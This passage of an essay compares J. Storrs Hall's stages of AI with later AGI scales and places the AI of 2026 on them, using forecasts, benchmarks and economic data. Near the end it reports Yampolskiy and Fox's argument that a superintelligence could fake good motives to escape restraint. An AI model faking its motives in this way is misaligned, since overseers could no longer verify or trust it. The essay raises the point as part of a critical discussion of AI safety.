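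In 2011 Hall forecast that within a decade AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professionals. This was wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with his doubts about Wikipedia a year earlier. *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (Hall, 2013) revised a model that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff had published in 1985. Hall considered Solomonoff's model arguably the first mathematical model of a technological singularity.

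None of these forecasts gives a year for the epihuman or hyperhuman stage. For AI in general, Hall's estimate in 2010 was "the next decade or two", or 2020 to 2030. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes public predictions made from 2000 onwards of the year by which human-level AI would be more likely than not. The median was 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Hall's estimate was earlier than both, and the AI of 2026 makes his range look much better than 2051.

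### The price of computing

Hall's optimism rested largely on hardware. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* he began with two estimates of the computing power needed to match a person. Kurzweil estimated 10,000 teraops (a teraop is a trillion operations a second), and the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated a hundred to a thousand times less. Hall considered the estimates consistent because Kurzweil assumed a machine would have to simulate the brain in detail, while Moravec assumed programmers would find ways to get the same results with less computation. He therefore used a range of 10 to 10,000 teraops.

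He then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would grow a thousandfold every decade, which means doubling every year. The table compares his figures with two graphics cards, the kind of chip on which most modern AI runs. Nvidia launched the GeForce GTX 480 in 2010 at $499 and the RTX 3080 in 2020 at $699, with peak speeds of about 1.35 and 29.8 teraflops. (A teraflop is a trillion operations a second on numbers with a fractional part.)

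| Year | Hall's forecast for $1,000 (teraops) | Hall's forecast for $1 million (teraops) | Nvidia card, per $1,000 (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.001 | 1 | – |
| 2010 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 43 |
| 2030 | 1,000,000 | – | – |

Hall's figure for 2010 was a little low, but his figure for 2020 was about 23 times too high. Price-performance rose 16-fold over the decade by this measure. The forum post *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* gives a consistent rate, with chip price-performance doubling every two to three years, or rising 10- to 32-fold a decade. Hall's 2020 figure is closer if lower-precision arithmetic counts. The 2020 card can do about 238 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, or 340 trillion per $1,000, and neural networks often work well enough at that precision. By 2010 Hall had reduced his expected gain for the next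 decade to a hundredfold.

In 2006, Hall projected that $1,000 would buy 10 teraops by 2013 and 10,000 by 2023. But he reasoned that a good decision-maker was worth at least $1 million to a corporation, and that this sum already bought about 63 teraops, within Moravec's range. He concluded that AI built from clever algorithms was "viable now" and lacked only the program.

Hall was much less encouraging in his 2007 article on self-improvement. He estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers in the world could run a human-level AI, and that even IBM's Blue Gene would only approximate a normal human intelligence. The tenth-fastest machine of 2006 ran at roughly 40 teraflops. By Hall's curve it should have cost less than $700,000, but he described all these machines as multimillion-dollar installations, so the curve underestimated prices even at the start. He also explained that 10 to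 100 teraops would be enough only for mature, highly optimised software, and that early versions would need more. A million dollars in 2006 might at best have bought the necessary hardware, but nobody would be able to write the software for many years.

Hall's range covers the computing power needed to run a mind, but leaves out the larger amount of computation needed to train one. A language model needs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each word or piece of a word it produces. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at 30 pieces a second it needs about 10 teraops, the bottom of Hall's range. Training it took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which would keep a 10-teraop machine busy for a thousand years. Companies bought thousands of chips to do this training instead of waiting for prices to fall.

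### A thousand times faster after ten years

Hall's claim that human-level AI would become a thousand times faster than a person within ten years rests on the same assumption about doubling. Most of his examples fit a thousandfold speed-up. The AI would take a college course in ten minutes, equivalent to a reasonable 167 hours of human study. It would write a book in two or three hours, equivalent to 2,000 to 3,000 hours, or a year or so of full-time writing. It would produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks, equivalent to about 38 years.

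Reading an average book in one second does not match a thousandfold speedup. A person needs about five hours, so a machine a thousand times faster would take 18 seconds. To finish in one second, it would have to be 18,000 times faster than a person.

If price-performance doubles only every two to three years, a thousandfold gain takes 20 to 30 years. After ten years the machine would be 10 to 32 times faster than a person, so it would finish the course in 5 to 17 hours and the lifetime's work in one to four years. It would still learn remarkably fast, but people could keep track of what it was doing.

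AI could read quickly long before it could do most human jobs, so it did not develop in this order. In *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023), Anthropic reported that it gave one of its models the whole of *The Great Gatsby* with one line altered, and the model found the change in 22 seconds. A person needs more than three hours to read the novel, so the model was about 500 times faster, though it was then well below an ordinary professional at most other work.

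### Where the AI of December 2026 belongs

The closest measure to Hall's test of doing human jobs is Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

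This is a very fast climb, but the best model still falls short on nearly three projects in five. The index also covers only work that a freelancer can do at a computer, which leaves out nursing, plumbing and most of what a manager does. By this test, AI is well inside the diahuman range.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge on guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

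Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so it is reasonable to call Claude epihuman in this field. It is harder to call it hyperhuman, because Hall's hyperhuman AI could outperform the scientific community at any task it took up. Claude succeeded on this problem where the whole profession had failed, but a mathematician guided it for much of the way.

Another project closely resembles Hall's picture of an epihuman AI as many copies of bright people working together. The classification of finite simple groups is a human proof of about 15,000 pages, spread over many articles. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math (2026) reported that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days, equivalent to more than 600 pages of the human proof a day, and had found errors in the published arguments. The agents worked under the direction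 of Axiom's staff, so they replaced a large team of specialists but not the people who would direct it.

Hall also cared about whether a machine could learn by itself and eventually choose what to learn. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. So AI can already choose what to find out next, once somebody has set the problem. But people chose the problems in this test, and that is often the harder part of a scientist's job. Developers also still plan the training runs in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

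Hall's other test was commercial. He thought an epihuman AI could earn $100 million a year. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, or 500 times that amount. However, customers are paying for a vast number of copies, and for the people who build and sell them. The revenue shows that the work is useful, but not that any one system could run a business.

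"Late diahuman" is therefore the best description of AI as a whole. Deep Blue's chess did not lead Hall to rate AI higher in 2007, and by the same standard, the AI of 2026 is below the epihuman stage, however good it is at mathematics. The comparison is a little unfair, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems can also write software and complete freelance projects. It is still useful to call them epihuman in mathematics, as long as nobody assumes they are at that level in everything else.

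### Has the diahuman phase changed much?

Hall expected this phase to have little effect on the human condition, except possibly through cheap robot labour. Output figures support this forecast so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Most of that increase comes from spending on AI rather than from anything AI has done. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

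Employment data show much the same pattern. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.0%, which is low, although hiring had stalled. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. It also estimated that data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend. These counts leave out firms that stop hiring beginners, and they mostly describe workplaces using older models. An AI that could do one freelance project in forty was unlikely to displace many people, but one that can do two in five might.

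Hall's reasoning fits daily life less well. He argued that artificial minds would be few compared with human ones, but a single model can talk to millions of people at once. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Sixty-eight per cent had asked AI for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though a survey like this can't be used to determine whether the loneliness came first. Many young people now get from AI some of the advice and company that friends and parents used to provide.

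Hall also expected that AI's discoveries would transform society only at the hyperhuman stage. Because its abilities have advanced unevenly, AI is already making major discoveries in mathematics while still failing at most freelance projects. Discoveries in other fields take longer to reach people. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

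## How later schemes divide the same ground

Hall gave no test for most of his stages, so placing the AI of 2026 on his scale takes considerable judgment. Four later schemes cover much of the same range but divide it at different points. Three of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as broadly capable as a person.

### Four ways to draw the lines

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as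 humans are cleverer than chimpanzees.

Hall compared an epihuman AI both to a thousand bright people and to one bright person given a thousand times as long. Under Bostrom's definitions, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person is a speed superintelligence, but a thousand bright people are not a collective superintelligence, because companies and universities of that size already exist. Hall's scale also has no place for quality superintelligence, since he doubted that any mind could be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

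Google DeepMind's scheme grades performance against people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, set five levels above "No AI":

- Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile (originally "Virtuoso")
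- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone

The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means fluent, literate English speakers. A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though the system may be far better at some.

Morris and colleagues also mark each system as narrow or general, so Deep Blue, which fitted awkwardly into Hall's stages, is Exceptional Narrow AI. They cover autonomy in a separate table, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. More capable systems can be given more autonomy, but people can still choose to give them less. Hall's prefix *hypo* meant both weaker than people and under their rule, which Morris and colleagues treat separately.

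OpenAI's five levels became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported on an internal document. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, with conversational language; reasoners, with human-level problem-solving; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and organisations, which can do the work of an organisation. Quartz reported more specifically that a reasoner should match a person with a doctorate and no access to tools, and that an agent should be able to act for its user for several days. OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress" in a post quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024).

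*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests, and gives each a weight of 10%. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

### Rough correspondences

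| Hall | Bostrom | DeepMind | OpenAI | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | None | Level 1 | Chatbots | Low scores |
| Diahuman | None | Levels 2 to 4 | Reasoners and agents | Higher scores, including 100% |
| Epihuman | Speed superintelligence, if it is one fast mind | Level 5 | Organisations | None |
| Hyperhuman | Collective superintelligence | Level 5 | None | None |
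| Parahuman | None | None | None | None |
| Allohuman | None | None | None | None |

A perfect score under the Hendrycks definition falls inside the diahuman phase because Hall's human range extends up to people like Newton, far beyond a well-educated adult. Innovators have no fixed place in the table because both a fairly weak program and a hyperhuman AI can aid in invention.

The parahuman and allohuman rows are empty partly by design. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, however it does it, so a machine gets no credit for being built on a human pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues test some of what Hall meant by "parahuman" as a skill, giving 2 points out of 100 for understanding what other people believe. In one of their questions, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the cashier, and the AI has to judge whether she is likely to know about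 the mould.

### GPT-6 Astra under three schemes

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It also collects Astra's very uneven results. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

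In mathematics alone, Astra reaches at least DeepMind's Level 4. Level 5 could be argued, because specialists wrote the FrontierMath problems in their own fields and probably no one person could solve nearly all of them.

Astra's general grade is harder to settle. Morris and colleagues require a general system to learn new skills, and there is good evidence that Astra can. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But it succeeded on only about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A typical professional would presumably match another professional's work about half the time, so Astra is below Level 2, Competent AGI, on whole projects. It is probably above Level 2 on most shorter tasks, such as explaining a contract or fixing a program. Level 2 therefore seems the fairest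 grade, though a grader who counted only whole projects would choose Level 1.

Astra does much better on OpenAI's scale. It is clearly a chatbot, and its mathematics is beyond that of most people with doctorates. It also meets the wording of Level 4, which requires only that a system can "aid in invention". By OpenAI's account, which AGI Society relays, a stronger internal model proposed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still under independent scrutiny in September 2026, but formalising and checking a proof contributes to research regardless of who had the idea.

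Level 3 is less certain than Level 4. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over AGI, Astra can keep working for days, but the longest job it can handle alone is 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. Whether it can act for "several days" therefore depends on how much failure its user will tolerate.

Astra is therefore second from the top on OpenAI's scale and second from the bottom on DeepMind's. One kind of success is enough to reach OpenAI's fourth level, whereas a DeepMind level requires adequate work on most tasks. On Hall's scale, Astra is late diahuman overall and epihuman in mathematics. This description fits Astra better than either number, mainly because Hall expected some abilities to be far more advanced than others.

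Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on AGI, says in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that he could do everything Astra does, but more slowly. At least for one expert's work, that resembles Bostrom's speed superintelligence.

### Can one rank describe uneven abilities?

GPT-5's marks out of ten, in the order Hendrycks and colleagues list the abilities, were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. They add up to 57, but a very different system that scored 5.7 on every ability would have the same total. The zero is for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything from one session to the next should be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere.

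The right way to combine the ten marks depends on how the abilities work together. Adding the marks implies that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Multiplying them and taking the tenth root gives the geometric mean, which is zero if any mark is zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits multiplication better than addition. They warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

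DeepMind has moved the same way with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a profile of ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, with a percentile for each. Generality may also need grading. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised DeepMind's division of AI systems into narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they replaced it with five levels based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered.

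There is still a good case for a single rank. If abilities tend to rise together, one number captures most of the difference between systems, as an IQ score does fairly well for people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which the abilities of many AI systems correlated strongly with the computing power used to train them. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 the following June, a clear rise. A government deciding which models need extra scrutiny also can't easily write a rule around a ten-part profile.

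A ranking works much better for comparing models with each other than for comparing a model with a person. Language models are similar in design and training, so they share many of the same gaps, and a better model is usually better at nearly everything. People have different gaps. A secretary remembers last week's meeting but can't prove theorems, so an employer can't tell from a single number whether Astra could replace her.

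### A person or an institution?

A machine reaches DeepMind's top level by outperforming every individual human. One slightly better than the best person in each field would qualify, and so would one that could outdo the whole of science. Hall put the first just into the epihuman stage and the second in the hyperhuman stage. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale ends even lower. They exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people because they want to define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

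One advantage of measuring machines against people is that both can take the same test. An institution's results depend partly on its money, customers, reputation and legal rights, and a shop can fail because it is on a quiet street. "Organisation" is also a very loose unit, since it covers both a bakery and Google.

Profit is a poor measure of machine intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hall thought an epihuman AI could earn $100 million a year, so a thousand of them would, by coincidence, bring in $100 billion annually.

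One reason to compare AI with institutions is that people do their most difficult work in groups. No individual can design and manufacture a modern computer chip alone. An AI that outperforms every individual engineer might still be unable to do what a chip company does, because that takes thousands of people who divide the work, check each other and keep going for years. AI also runs as many copies at once, so a test of one copy leaves out much of what its owner can do with it. A public authority worried about the effects of AI would want to know what all the copies can do together.

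Tests of institutional work also expose weaknesses that exams miss. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, and the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without much thought. Many people run shops successfully even though they could never solve a FrontierMath problem.

Hall compared machines with individuals at the lower stages of his scale and with groups at the upper ones. This makes sense, because comparison with individuals stops being informative once a machine has passed them all. OpenAI's scale makes a similar change at its top level, organisations. Both that level and Hall's epihuman stage describe AI that does the work of a company, but only Hall specified the company's size.

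### Can anyone measure a level?

Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark. They did not say which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass, except that the share should be very high but probably below 100%. It's easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has, since that takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

The follow-up by Burnell and colleagues is more definite, but its comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, instead of the skilled adults used for the original levels. Suppose that one adult in fifty can program and that an AI is better than half of those who can. It would be at the 50th percentile of programmers, and so Competent under the original rule, but it would be better than 99% of the sample. The difference would be smaller for faculties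 that everybody uses, such as memory. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical systems and have not yet used it to rate a real one.

Another difficulty is deciding what to test. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, since that is what people use, but they admit that this is a bit like calling someone more intelligent for having a calculator. By that rule, 99.9% is the better figure for Astra as OpenAI supplies it, though 62.7% is better for comparing it with rivals under equal conditions.

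Some researchers think these problems call for stricter rules. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level. To count as self-improving, for instance, an AI must keep gaining ability relative to the resources it uses for at least seven consecutive days in at least one field. Anyone can check this rule, but the choice of seven days is arbitrary, and a different number would move systems to a different level even though they hadn't changed.

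Even so, imperfect measurement has been useful. Before Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a user impressed by its essays might not have guessed that it would get zero for storing memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates their definition highly for saying exactly whom the machine has to match. The audit also finds that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted. That would have mattered to Hall, who wanted a machine that would eventually decide for itself what to learn.

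Human tests are of little help above the human range, because a perfect score doesn't show how much more a machine could do. Burnell and colleagues note that even the best score in a human sample is hard to estimate statistically, which makes "better than everyone" difficult to verify. For the epihuman and hyperhuman stages, the practical alternative is to compare results, for example by asking how many specialists would need how many years to do the same work. Hall's headcounts suit that approach, but the comparison still relies on estimates of what the specialists would have done.

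### Who has used Hall's terms

The clearest academic use of Hall's scheme is by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose survey of minds lists all six terms and who also used "hyperhuman" in writing about self-improvement. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Yampolskiy and Fox, cites Hall for the view that the differences between "infrahuman, human-level, and superhuman intelligences are essential". The paper adopts his general point but not his terms, and its single superhuman class covers both the epihuman and hyperhuman stages.

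Yampolskiy and Fox also cite Hall's hope that early AIs might adopt good motives that outsiders can verify, and keep them after becoming powerful enough to cheat. They doubt that this would restrain a superintelligence, because it could do even better by faking the motives.

Little evidence suggests that Hall influenced the later scales. Morris and colleagues discuss nine earlier definitions of AGI, but not Hall's stages. Neither Burnell and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues cite him, though Hendrycks's co-author Steve Omohundro spoke at the same 2007 summit as Hall. Both groups cite Mark Gubrud, who used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which later published Hall's posts on AI. DeepMind now calls its highest level "Superhuman", the word Hall had rejected.
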